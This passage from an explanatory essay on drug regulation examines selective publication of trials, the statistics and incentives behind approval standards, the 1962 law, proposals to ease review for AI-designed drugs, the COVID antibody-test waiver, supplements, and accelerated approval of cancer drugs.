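Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, which express how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, relative to how widely patients' scores varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher. When the researchers used the FDA's figures for only the published trials, the average was 0.37. So a little over half of the exaggeration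 came from missing trials, and the rest from how the articles reported the published ones.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo once the researchers pooled all its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. The study covered only one class of drug and did not examine side effects. It may also have counted a few trials as unpublished because they appeared only in articles that combined several studies. The researchers could not tell whether companies had held results back or journals had turned them down. Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's co-authors, had named such selective publication the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). The review *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples in 40 medical conditions. AI developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish.

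This is strong evidence that reviewers with full access get a more accurate picture than readers of published articles, but weaker evidence that these reviewers correct sellers' claims. The FDA knew about the failed trials for years while doctors kept reading the flattering articles. For eight of the drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The FDA used what it knew in approving drugs and deciding what their labels said, but it didn't correct the medical literature.

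The literature has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* under the same title, examining 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA judged positive. They had also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six of those 15 were unpublished, including five trials of vilazodone. The effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the gap had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

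In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials publicly and post basic results. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause it. If they are right, much of the improvement came from giving everyone else some of the access the FDA already had.

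### Evidence that sellers would not produce

Even a reviewer with complete access can only assess trials that someone has run. Before Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, company scientists had raised concerns that it might harm the heart. None of Merck's approval trials was designed to test this, and the FDA approved the drug. The key evidence emerged only when Merck sought approval for another use and had to run new trials. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, and nearly 30,000 people brought claims against the company.

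Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor, has argued that the FDA's main job is to get such evidence produced, and Kapczynski develops the idea. A trial can cost many millions of dollars, but once the results are out anyone can use them. A patent solves only half of this problem. It gives a company a reason to look for favorable evidence about its drug, because only that company can sell it, but it gives no one a similar reason to look for unfavorable evidence. A rival that proves a drug dangerous pays for the whole trial and shares the benefit with every other competitor. Without regulation, companies will therefore run too few of the trials that might reflect badly on a drug. The FDA makes the company pay for evidence that could go against it by keeping the drug off the market until the company has tested it properly.

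This theory explains some rules that look odd if the FDA's only purpose is to protect patients. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any use, but the manufacturer may generally promote it only for the uses that the FDA has approved. If the aim were only to protect patients from dangerous uses, the rules would presumably restrict doctors too. Eisenberg argues that the manufacturer is the one able to run a trial, and the limit on promotion gives it a reason to do so. The theory also explains why dietary supplements face weaker rules. Few sellers can patent a natural substance, so requiring expensive trials would probably remove supplements from the shops without producing much evidence about them.

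Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, would take away the FDA's power to ban drugs and let it compete with private certifiers. Kapczynski replies that certifiers could not do the same work. One drug application ran to 417,000 pages, and the FDA office that reviews new drugs has more than 1,000 staff. Private reviewers have no right to see a company's data or to demand more of it. Health insurers have the money, but they would concentrate on expensive drugs and have a reason to find fault with them. An insurer that published its findings would also help competitors who had paid nothing.

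Kapczynski's reply works well against certifiers who rely on published studies, but less well against other ways of getting the evidence. A government could pay for trials, as Kapczynski suggests for unapproved uses of existing drugs, or make companies publish their data. Outside researchers would still lack the power to make a company answer questions or run another trial, and a law that gave them that power would in effect make them small regulators.

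### How can an outsider tell which expert to trust?

Most people will never read a drug application, so they have to decide whom to believe without checking the evidence. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a layperson can compare how well rival experts argue, ask how many other experts agree with them, look at their credentials, consider what they stand to gain, and check how often they have been right before.

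Counting experts is risky because, as Goldman warns, extra opinions add little unless they were formed at least partly independently. Anyone who had looked up those antidepressants in the journals would have found 48 articles in favour and three against, but all of them reported on trials sponsored by drug companies. Looking at the experts' financial interests would have helped more, since the FDA's reviewers did not earn money from each sale. Track records are useful too, but they build up slowly for credence goods because it can take years to learn whether a verdict was right.

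Regulators can also agree and be wrong. Reviewers have similar training and read applications that companies tailored to them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FDA's Bad Medicine* argues that much of the relevant knowledge is dispersed and never reaches reviewers, so they approve some harmful drugs and block some useful ones. Doctors and patients often notice rare side effects first, which is why the FDA collects their reports, but they are poor judges of whether a drug works. The best protection against a shared mistake is a test whose result can contradict what everyone expected. Companies presumably expected their antidepressants to succeed in trials, but by the FDA's count about half the trials did not succeed.

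Outsiders have sometimes been right before the authorities. Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed patent medicines while federal law still allowed them, and an outside researcher spotted the problem with the Tamiflu review. Grossman (2019) describes how food and drug regulation, once left to officials and experts, became a target of successful activism. Patients also know things that no reviewer can find in the data, such as how much risk they would accept for a chance of living longer. But people remember the outsiders who were right, and other patients campaigned just as sincerely for Laetrile, which did not work.

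Outsiders can spot a possible danger, and reviewers with access to patients' records can then check it. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled summaries of past trials and reported that the diabetes drug Avandia seemed to raise the risk of heart attacks. The FDA restricted the drug and later re-examined the main trial of its safety for the heart. It went back through the forms where doctors had recorded patients' illnesses and deaths, gathered more data on hundreds of people, and found several deaths that the original count had missed. In 2013 it concluded that the evidence did not show a higher risk of heart attack, and lifted most of the restrictions. Nissen and Wolski had good reason to raise the alarm, but they could not have done this check without the patients' records.

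## How strict should a test be, and what does strictness cost?

A reviewer who has seen all the data still has to decide how much proof is enough. Demanding more proof keeps out worthless drugs, but it also blocks or delays some good ones and discourages companies from developing others. How worthwhile this is depends heavily on the share of companies' proposed drugs that work, which the regulator's own rules influence.

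### What a second trial buys

Suppose companies put 1,000 candidate drugs through a pivotal trial and 100 of them work. The trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. A drug that does nothing passes by luck 2.5% of the time.

Of the 100 working drugs, 90 pass. Of the 900 inert ones, 22.5 pass on average. That makes 112.5 approvals, 80% of them for drugs that work. One approved drug in five is inert, even though the test passes only 2.5% of inert drugs, because inert candidates outnumber working ones nine to one.

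Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The probability that a drug works, given that it passed, is:

(share that work × chance that a working drug passes) ÷ (chance that any drug passes)

= (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.025)

= 0.09 ÷ 0.1125 = 0.80

The calculation is quicker with odds. A working drug is 36 times as likely to pass as an inert one (0.90 ÷ 0.025), so each positive trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 36 to 9 after one positive trial, which is 4 to 1, or 80% again. After two positive trials they are 144 to 1, or just over 99%.

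Only 81 of the 100 working drugs pass both trials, so requiring a second trial raises the number of working drugs the regulator loses from 10 to 19. It also keeps out about 22 more inert drugs. These figures also depend on the two trials not sharing a flaw.

### Who bothers to apply

So far the 1,000 candidates have been fixed, but companies choose which drugs to test, and they know the rules in advance. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. A company that knew its drug was inert, but was willing to sell it anyway, would pass about one trial in 40. At the lower figure, 40 trials would cost $1.2 billion, so the gamble would be profitable only if approval were worth more than that.

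If the regulator requires two trials, one after the other, an inert drug gets through once in 1,600 attempts. The company pays for 1,600 first trials, plus second trials for the 40 drugs that pass the first. That is 1,640 trials, or about $49 billion.

Few companies are certain about their drugs either way. The same arithmetic gives the least that approval must be worth for a trial to make sense at different levels of confidence:

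| What the company believes | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| The drug certainly works | $33 million | $70 million |
| The drug has a 1 in 10 chance of working | $267 million | $409 million |
| The drug is certainly inert | $1.2 billion | $49 billion |

Requiring a second trial makes bluffing about 40 times as expensive, while an honest long shot needs a market only about 50% larger to be worth testing. But the strict rule deters companies from testing a long shot that would earn $300 million, which they would test under the lenient rule. The 19% leaves out such drugs because it counts only drugs that companies tested.

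The lenient rule could also attract more poor candidates. If that cut the share of candidates that work from 10% to 5%, the chance that a drug with one positive trial works would fall from 80% to 65%.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of calculation into a general theory. In its opening example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of inert drugs and 80% of working ones. When approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests an inert drug loses $5 million on average, so none does and every approved drug works. When approval is worth $1 billion, a company that tests an inert drug gains $40 million on average. If inert drugs are 20 times as common as working ones, 56% of approved drugs are then inert, even though the statistical test hasn't changed.

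They also tried simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming $50 million in trial costs and an approval worth $10 billion. If both of two trials must succeed, a company that tests a placebo loses $44 million on average. If one trial with a tougher threshold is enough, the company breaks even. If success in either of two trials is enough, it gains $444 million. That last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one positive trial and one negative one.

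Their remedy is to tie the reward to the evidence. The company pays C for the trial, and the result, Z, sets a cap, f(Z), on its profit. The regulator accepts only caps that average no more than C when the drug is ineffective, so a company that knows its drug doesn't work can't expect to make money by testing it. Dividing such a cap by C gives an "e-value", a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug doesn't work. Bates and colleagues prove that, for a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants, caps of this kind give the best protection against the worst possible mix.

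In the simplest case, a company that pays C for a trial and could earn at most R from approval will choose an all-or-nothing test with a false-approval rate of C ÷ R. For a $30 million trial and a $1.2 billion market, that rate is 2.5%, the conventional figure. At the same trial cost, the rate would be 0.25% for a drug that could earn $12 billion and 20% for one that could earn $150 million. By this measure, the conventional standard is too lax for blockbusters and needlessly strict for drugs with small markets.

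The FDA doesn't cap profits. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they left out lawsuits, sceptical insurers and reputational damage, all of which discourage bluffing. They also assume that a company knows whether its drug works. They answer that companies have an almost endless supply of abandoned candidates, and a rule that makes inert drugs profitable would encourage them to retry many of them. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also models how the approval threshold affects a company's decisions about taking part and gathering evidence. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that a regulator who doesn't know what companies believe can estimate its share of false approvals only if the companies' choices reveal some of what they believe.

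*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that is unsure of its drug's quality but has a better first estimate than the regulator. The company can pay for up to two experiments, whose results are public, and can apply, test again or give up as the results come in. The regulator sets a higher quality standard than the company would. Makers of the worst drugs give up because they expect a refusal. Makers of drugs just below the standard still apply, and the regulator can't reliably tell these drugs from slightly better ones, so it approves some drugs that fall short of the standard and rejects some that meet it.

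In the model, a company's size affects the regulator's errors differently depending on how long the drug was tested. Testing is cheaper for large companies, so when a small one applies after little testing, the regulator suspects it of avoiding a test that its drug might fail. The regulator refuses more of these applications, which means fewer false approvals and more false rejections. After long testing, a small company that kept paying for tests despite a bad result probably believes in its drug, so the regulator is more willing to approve the drug, and more bad drugs from small companies get through.

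Carpenter and Ting tested this on two sets of drugs. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they treated later safety warnings on the label as a sign of error. For 1,071 drugs from a longer and more recent period, they used withdrawals in other rich countries. Among drugs that larger companies had developed slowly, errors fell as company size rose. The evidence that errors rose with company size for quickly developed drugs was much weaker, and in the label data it reached statistical significance only in a group of 18. A new warning is also a crude sign of error, because a rare side effect can emerge even after a sensible approval.

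### When a high standard stops research

A strict regulator can also end up with less evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company and a regulator who start with the same information and see the same results as they come in. The company pays for the research and profits from approval whether or not the drug works. It keeps testing while approval looks likely enough to justify the cost. It quits when the results turn bad, and it quits sooner if the standard is higher.

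A regulator who can always ask for another study is tempted to do so, because the company pays for it. Companies foresee this and drop some drugs that more research would have shown to be worth approving. The regulator does better by committing in advance to a fixed, somewhat lower standard, because companies then do more research and both sides gain. Henry and Ottaviani compare the open-ended arrangement to the 1938 law and the fixed standard to the system after 1962. If that comparison is right, the later law required more proof but also gave companies a clearer target.

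They also show that when research is expensive enough, society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop testing. The company then stops as soon as it has just enough evidence to persuade doctors and patients. More bad drugs get through, but companies abandon fewer good ones. This conclusion depends on everyone seeing every result, and doctors who read about antidepressants in the journals saw a selection that made the drugs look better than the full results did.

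The models reach different conclusions largely because they assume different things about what companies know. Strictness is useful when companies can already tell that a drug is probably bad, because it discourages them from pursuing it, but when they know no more than the regulator, it mainly cuts research short.

### What did the 1962 law cost?

In 1962, Congress made drug approval stricter by requiring proof that drugs work. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, count 233 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) introduced in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966, and 76 from 1967 to 1971. They cite one estimate that the cost of developing such a drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million over roughly the same decade.

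In 1973, Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure how much of this fall the law caused. He worked out how the number of new drugs had followed demand for medical care between 1948 and 1962, measuring demand by factors such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to forecast how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, the forecast was 41 a year. The actual average was about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 to the law.

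Patients lose little when useless drugs stay off the market. The Becker Friedman Institute explains that Peltzman therefore compared what patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs with what they lost when effective ones never appeared. He found the loss much larger. Ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after 1962. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes his conclusion that the 1962 law worked like "an arbitrary marketing quota", cutting good drugs along with bad.

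The weakest step is attributing the whole gap to the law. Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman's forecast used only demand, so it counts anything that made drugs harder to discover or develop after 1962 as an effect of regulation. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have adopted some of it anyway to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and companies directly. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that risky new drugs would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". The FDA's commissioner pointed out that new drugs were becoming rarer in Britain, France and Germany too.

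The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady and only minor ones had disappeared. The evidence doesn't support this well. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, and new drugs' share of prescription drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5%.

Peltzman's figure for ineffective drugs is also hard to reconcile with the Drug Efficacy Study, which found no proven use for about 35% of the older products it reviewed. The two counts cover different things because the study included many combinations and repackaged ingredients. But Edward Freis's panels had found experts relying on testimonials for several types of heart drug, so a good reputation among experts was weak evidence that a drug worked. If Peltzman's experts rated drugs too highly, he underestimated the waste that the law prevented.

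The 1962 law very probably kept some good drugs from patients. Peltzman's figure of 25 drugs a year is closer to an upper limit on that loss than to a measurement of it.

### Late drugs and invisible victims

Other critics looked at drugs that arrived late, a delay they called the "drug lag". Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that from 1963 to 1973 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. The FDA approved only two for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975. A Heritage Foundation paper cites Peltzman's estimate that the law added two years or more to the time drugs took to reach the market.

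William Wardell, a physician who studied the lag, estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but note that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no later study that had confirmed or refuted it. The number deserves little weight, but people must have died because an effective heart drug was delayed for years.

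Some of the lag had little to do with how much proof the law required, so an agency can become faster without becoming more lenient. According to the Cato Institute article, new managers in the FDA's heart and kidney division helped clear the backlog of blood-pressure drugs. After 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, approval times fell appreciably but the time spent on trials did not.

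*Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits". But companies had tested those vaccines in randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the case is a stronger argument for deciding quickly than for accepting weak evidence.

Critics also argue that regulators will always lean towards delay because its victims are hard to identify. When an approved drug kills people, their families can name it, sue and testify to Congress. Someone who dies of heart disease a few years before a good drug arrives usually has no idea that it was late. Officials therefore risk a scandal if they approve a harmful drug, but very little if they delay a good one. Researchers face the same difficulty, and Carpenter and Ting confined their data to false approvals because it is almost impossible to know which drugs regulators everywhere have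 wrongly rejected.

This argument is serious, but it has exceptions. People with HIV knew that drugs were in development and campaigned hard for them, and in the 1990s new rules let the FDA accept surrogate endpoints. The victims of a useless drug are also invisible. If a patient takes an inert heart pill and dies, the death looks like any other from heart disease. Victims are easy to count only when a drug does unusual damage, as thalidomide did. So officials may well be too afraid of dangerous drugs, but it doesn't follow that they demand too much proof that drugs work.

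### Should the threshold depend on the disease?

A patient with a fatal illness and no treatment has more to lose from the rejection of an effective drug than someone with a mild condition. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what chance of approving an ineffective drug would do the least total harm for different diseases. The usual chance is 2.5%, but they put the best figure between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

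Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version of the paper. They score harm per patient from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). A false approval exposes patients to side effects, which they score at 0.07 for every disease, using national data on harm from medical treatment. A false rejection leaves patients with the disease, so its score depends on how deadly and disabling the disease is. They also count harm during the trial, when volunteers may be taking a useless drug or other patients may be waiting for a good one. They then search for the trial size and threshold that minimise the expected harm.

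| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

On these figures, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lenient as it should be for diabetes. But the scores are averages. Someone with advanced prostate cancer is much sicker than the typical prostate cancer patient and could reasonably want a looser standard than 1.2%.

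The results also depend on assuming that half of all candidates work. If only 10% do, the same formula gives a best threshold for pancreatic cancer of roughly 4% instead of 28%. If a regulator still used a 28% threshold, only about 28% of the drugs it approved would work.

Bates and colleagues add that the analysis leaves out how a looser standard would change who applies. With a 28% threshold and a $30 million trial, testing an inert drug becomes profitable once approval is worth about $108 million, compared with $1.2 billion under the usual standard. Desperate patients would be an obvious market for such drugs, as they were for Laetrile. The case for varying the standard by disease is still strong, but these two corrections make the gap between diseases much smaller than it appears in the table.

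### Should regulators be less sceptical of drugs designed by AI?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the share of candidates that work is about to rise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he predicts that AI will send many more drugs to regulators, and that these drugs will be safer and have larger effects. He says drug agencies designed their procedures on the assumption that candidates often fail, which is partly why a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through them. He wants agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments and to consider "more radical and flexible" forms of accelerated approval. He also wants them to avoid "excessive skepticism" about treatments that work unexpectedly well. (The same essay asks for stricter testing of AI models themselves.)

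Amodei accepts that nobody wants reforms that produce "a crop of snake-oil drugs". Whether his reforms would produce them depends on the numbers in the earlier example.

If half of all candidates work, the odds that a given drug works start at 1 to 1. One positive trial raises them to 36 to 1, so about 97% of approved drugs work, compared with 80% when a tenth of candidates do. A second trial also becomes much harder to justify. Per 1,000 candidates, it keeps out about 12 inert drugs but also 45 working ones, compared with 22 inert drugs and nine working ones when only a tenth work. Amodei's reasoning is therefore sound if he is right about the share of candidates that work. Prasad and Makary defended the FDA's one-trial default in much the same way, arguing that two trials suited a time when companies tested substances with little biological promise.

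However, the share of drugs that work may be higher than 10% before the trial. The FDA says that 25–30% of drugs move on from phase 3, which would mean that roughly a third of the drugs entering it work, if the example's error rates are about right. In that case, one positive trial already makes it about 95% likely that a drug works, and raising the initial share from a third to a half would add only two or three percentage points.

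The number of inert drugs approved also depends on how many candidates are tested, and Amodei expects many more candidates. If companies tested 10,000 drugs and half worked, requiring one trial of each would let through about 125 inert ones, compared with about 22 from the original 1,000 candidates. A larger proportion of approved drugs would work, but more inert drugs would reach the market.

A lower standard also matters less the more effective AI-designed drugs turn out to be, because trials need fewer patients to detect larger effects. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to a quarter. Montazerhodjat and Lo list a conventional trial that needs 1,345 patients per group to detect a small effect 90% of the time. For an effect twice as large, about 336 would be enough. Amodei himself says that larger effects will make trials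 smaller and cheaper without any structural reform.

Some of his proposals would change the quality of the evidence as well as the time needed to collect it. For example, a "synthetic control arm" replaces some or all of the untreated patients in a trial with a comparison group built from existing data. If the patients in that group differ from the ones taking the drug, researchers may attribute to the drug a difference that was there from the start. Predictions about toxicity are easier to accept because researchers can check them against animal results for many drugs before relying on them.

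To justify less scepticism, Amodei would need evidence that a larger share of candidate drugs now work, but the essay gives no success rates for AI-designed drugs. Those rates would not be hard to collect. With the example's error rates, about 11% of candidates pass a trial when a tenth of them work, and 46% pass when half do. A few dozen completed trials could tell these cases apart if someone counted every AI-designed drug that entered a trial, including the ones whose makers quietly dropped them. It would be best to collect the rates before relaxing the standard, because a higher pass rate afterwards could just mean that the test was easier.

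Regulators would also need a way to keep weaker applicants from using the easier test. Almost any company can use AI somewhere in its research and call the result AI-designed. Suppose a regulator believed that half of AI-designed drugs worked. It could let its false-approval rate rise from 2.5% to 22.5% and still expect 80% of the approved drugs to work. But companies would then have a financial reason to test even an inert drug once approval was worth $133 million. If enough poor candidates arrived to bring the share of tested drugs that work back to 10%, only 31% of approved drugs would work.

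The easier path therefore has to depend on something that a weak applicant can't easily copy. One candidate is a design method's full record, including its failures. The FDA has drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods as the main analysis in drug trials, which could give such a record a formal role. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that these methods combine a trial's data with a "prior", a summary of outside information such as earlier trials. A company whose previous 20 drugs had mostly succeeded could start with a more favorable prior than one that had only bought the same software. Reviewers would have to check that record as carefully as they check a trial, because a company that chose its own prior would have an incentive to make it generous.

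## When drug and device rules were eased, did the evidence get worse?

Congress and the FDA have eased the rules often enough that researchers can study this question with real cases, not models alone. They have let whole types of product skip review, allowed cancer drugs onto the market before anyone knew whether the drugs helped patients live longer, and moved medical devices into categories with lighter requirements. Researchers can treat these changes as natural experiments, but imperfect ones, because officials choose what to ease and when. Officials tend to ease rules in an emergency, for dying patients, or for products they already think are safe, and any of those circumstances could affect the results.

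### Seven weeks of unreviewed antibody tests

On 16 March 2020, the FDA let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection in the blood, before the agency had reviewed them. A company had to check its own test, notify the FDA and state that the agency had not reviewed the product, but it did not have to hand over its data. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (May 2020), Shah and Shuren gave the agency's reasons: an error seemed less dangerous because doctors were not supposed to use these tests to diagnose a current infection, and officials badly wanted to know how far the virus had spread.

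Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA they planned to sell tests, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the newcomers included companies that had been selling scar lotion and "male enhancement powder". One firm falsely announced that it had FDA authorisation. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it wrongly thought could diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that the test would correctly clear 97% of people who had never been infected, but the real figure was close to 20%.

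The FDA listed these tests on its website, and West and colleagues argue that the listing made unreviewed products look official. The same confusion had helped sell Dr. Johnson's cancer tablets a century earlier.

On 4 May the FDA reversed the policy. Companies now had 10 business days to apply for emergency authorisation and submit their data. The agency also required a test to detect at least 90% of past infections and to give a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never been infected. By then it had individually authorised only 12 antibody tests.

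The government had meanwhile started testing the products itself, mostly at a laboratory sponsored by the National Cancer Institute. According to the FDA, each evaluation used 30 frozen blood samples known to contain antibodies and 80 collected before 2020. By January 2021 the government had published 91 evaluations. Among tests for IgG, the longer-lasting kind of antibody, the share of positive samples detected ranged from 27% to 100%. Specificity, the share of negative samples correctly identified as negative, ranged from 58% to 100%.

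Low specificity matters most when few people have had the disease. If 5% of a town has been infected, at most 11% of the positive results from a test with 58% specificity will be correct, even if it detects every past infection. Someone who believed a false positive might stop taking precautions. The May policy still left users with much uncertainty, because only about 49% of the positive results from a test that just met the FDA's new standards would be correct. Shah and Shuren warned about this and suggested that some people might need two tests.

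Counts of failed tests can easily overstate how badly the products did. *Evaluation of the analytical performance of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody test kits*, a Japanese study, counts 37 kits in the American evaluation that had authorisation by October 2021 and 65 that had fallen short. However, the FDA's "removed" category includes tests whose makers never applied for authorisation, and a few of the evaluated tests never went on sale in the United States. The samples were also not random. A test that detects 27 of 30 positive samples could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

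Shuren returned to the episode in February 2021, this time with Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's diagnostics office. They concluded that, knowing what they now knew, they "would not have permitted" sales without review (quoted in Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). By then the agency had dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign firms on an import inspection list, according to Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests*.

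The waiver was one of several causes. White House briefings mentioned antibody testing 45 times, 113 members of Congress urged the government to roll the tests out quickly, and insurers had to cover them at no cost to patients. Britain, Spain and Slovakia also bought large numbers of bad tests. The virus was new, so some early tests would have been poor under any rules. Shuren and Stenzel accepted that other factors may have drawn companies in, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". That seems about right, because demand attracted the sellers, but under the waiver nobody separated the good tests from the bad before people bought them.

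Reviewing tests slowly can also do great harm. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that rapid home tests would have averted 117,000 deaths if they had been available to Americans from June to December 2020. Unlike antibody tests, they detect current infections, so they could have stopped people from spreading the virus. The National Cancer Institute's panel was an alternative to both slow review and no review, and Shuren and Stenzel wanted the government to have something like it ready before the next outbreak.

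### Supplements and the 1994 Act

The exemption for dietary supplements has lasted more than thirty years, compared with seven weeks for the antibody waiver. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without first showing the FDA that they work. It may not claim that a supplement treats a disease, but it may say that it "supports" the joints or the immune system. The company is supposed to have evidence for such a claim, and the label must say that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. If a supplement turns out to be dangerous, the FDA has to prove this before forcing it off the market.

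In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department asked sellers of 127 supplements for weight loss or immune support to produce their evidence. On the whole, the evidence did not meet the FDA's guidance on what counts as reliable. A fifth of the labels also carried disease claims that the law forbids.

Other researchers have compared supplements' contents with their labels. Pieter Cohen and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) bought 25 brands of melatonin gummies, a sleep aid, and found that 22 were more than 10% off the stated dose. One product had no detectable melatonin, and the others contained 74% to 347% of the labeled amount. Jenna Tucker and colleagues (2018) counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found hidden drugs between 2007 and 2016, mostly products for sexual performance, weight loss or building muscle. That count is weak evidence of how common hidden drugs are in supplements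 generally, because the FDA looks hardest at products it already suspects.

Wrong doses and hidden drugs are poor evidence against the 1994 Act, though, because both are illegal under it. The Act let the FDA set manufacturing standards, which it did in 2007, so a mislabelled gummy is a failure of enforcement. Canada offers a rough comparison, because companies there need a licence, granted on paperwork, before they can sell a natural health product. When Lauren Erland and Praveen Saxena tested 31 melatonin products bought in Canada, they still found doses from 83% below the label to 478% above it, so such a licence evidently doesn't guarantee that the label is accurate.

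The Act's effect on claims is easier to see. The government often pays for trials of popular supplements. In one publicly funded trial, about 3,000 older people took ginkgo or a placebo, and researchers reported in 2008 that ginkgo did not prevent dementia. Shops kept selling it for memory. This fits Rebecca Eisenberg's argument that companies rarely pay for evidence that could go against them unless a regulator requires it.

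Still, nobody measured the quality of supplement claims in the same way before 1994, and the earlier rules were also weak because Congress had limited the FDA's power over vitamins in 1976. The supplement market therefore shows how little evidence sellers produce when they don't have to, but not how much worse the evidence became after 1994.

### Cancer drugs approved early

The FDA usually grants accelerated approval to cancer drugs based on evidence that tumours shrank or stopped growing for a while, which it accepts as "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. A confirmatory trial is supposed to prove that benefit later.

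Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, identified 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use, that had more than five years of follow-up. In 20 of them (43%), a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 (41%), it showed neither. The other seven still had no results after a median of 6.3 years.

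The FDA nevertheless gave regular approval in 29 of the 46 cases, at least nine more than had shown either benefit. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions to regular approval among drugs that entered the pathway between 2013 and 2023. Only 40% were based on longer survival. Most of the rest relied on another surrogate, such as how long patients lived before their tumours grew, even though the later test was supposed to replace the surrogate. One conversion was granted despite a negative trial.

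A trial that finds no gain in survival doesn't prove that a drug is useless. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which narrows the difference between the groups, and some trials are too small to detect a modest gain. This record also isn't unique to accelerated approval. Courtney Davis and colleagues (2017) looked at 68 uses of cancer drugs that the European regulator had approved from 2009 to 2013, mostly through its ordinary route, and found evidence that the drug lengthened or improved patients' lives in 35 of them (51%). These drugs aren't closely matched with those given accelerated approval, but the comparison suggests that much of the problem lies in how regulators judge cancer drugs generally.

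Companies have also been slow to complete the trials they promised. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite a finding that nearly half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were recent, so their trials may have needed more time. But the figure fits the poor record of follow-up studies for the drugs approved in 2008.

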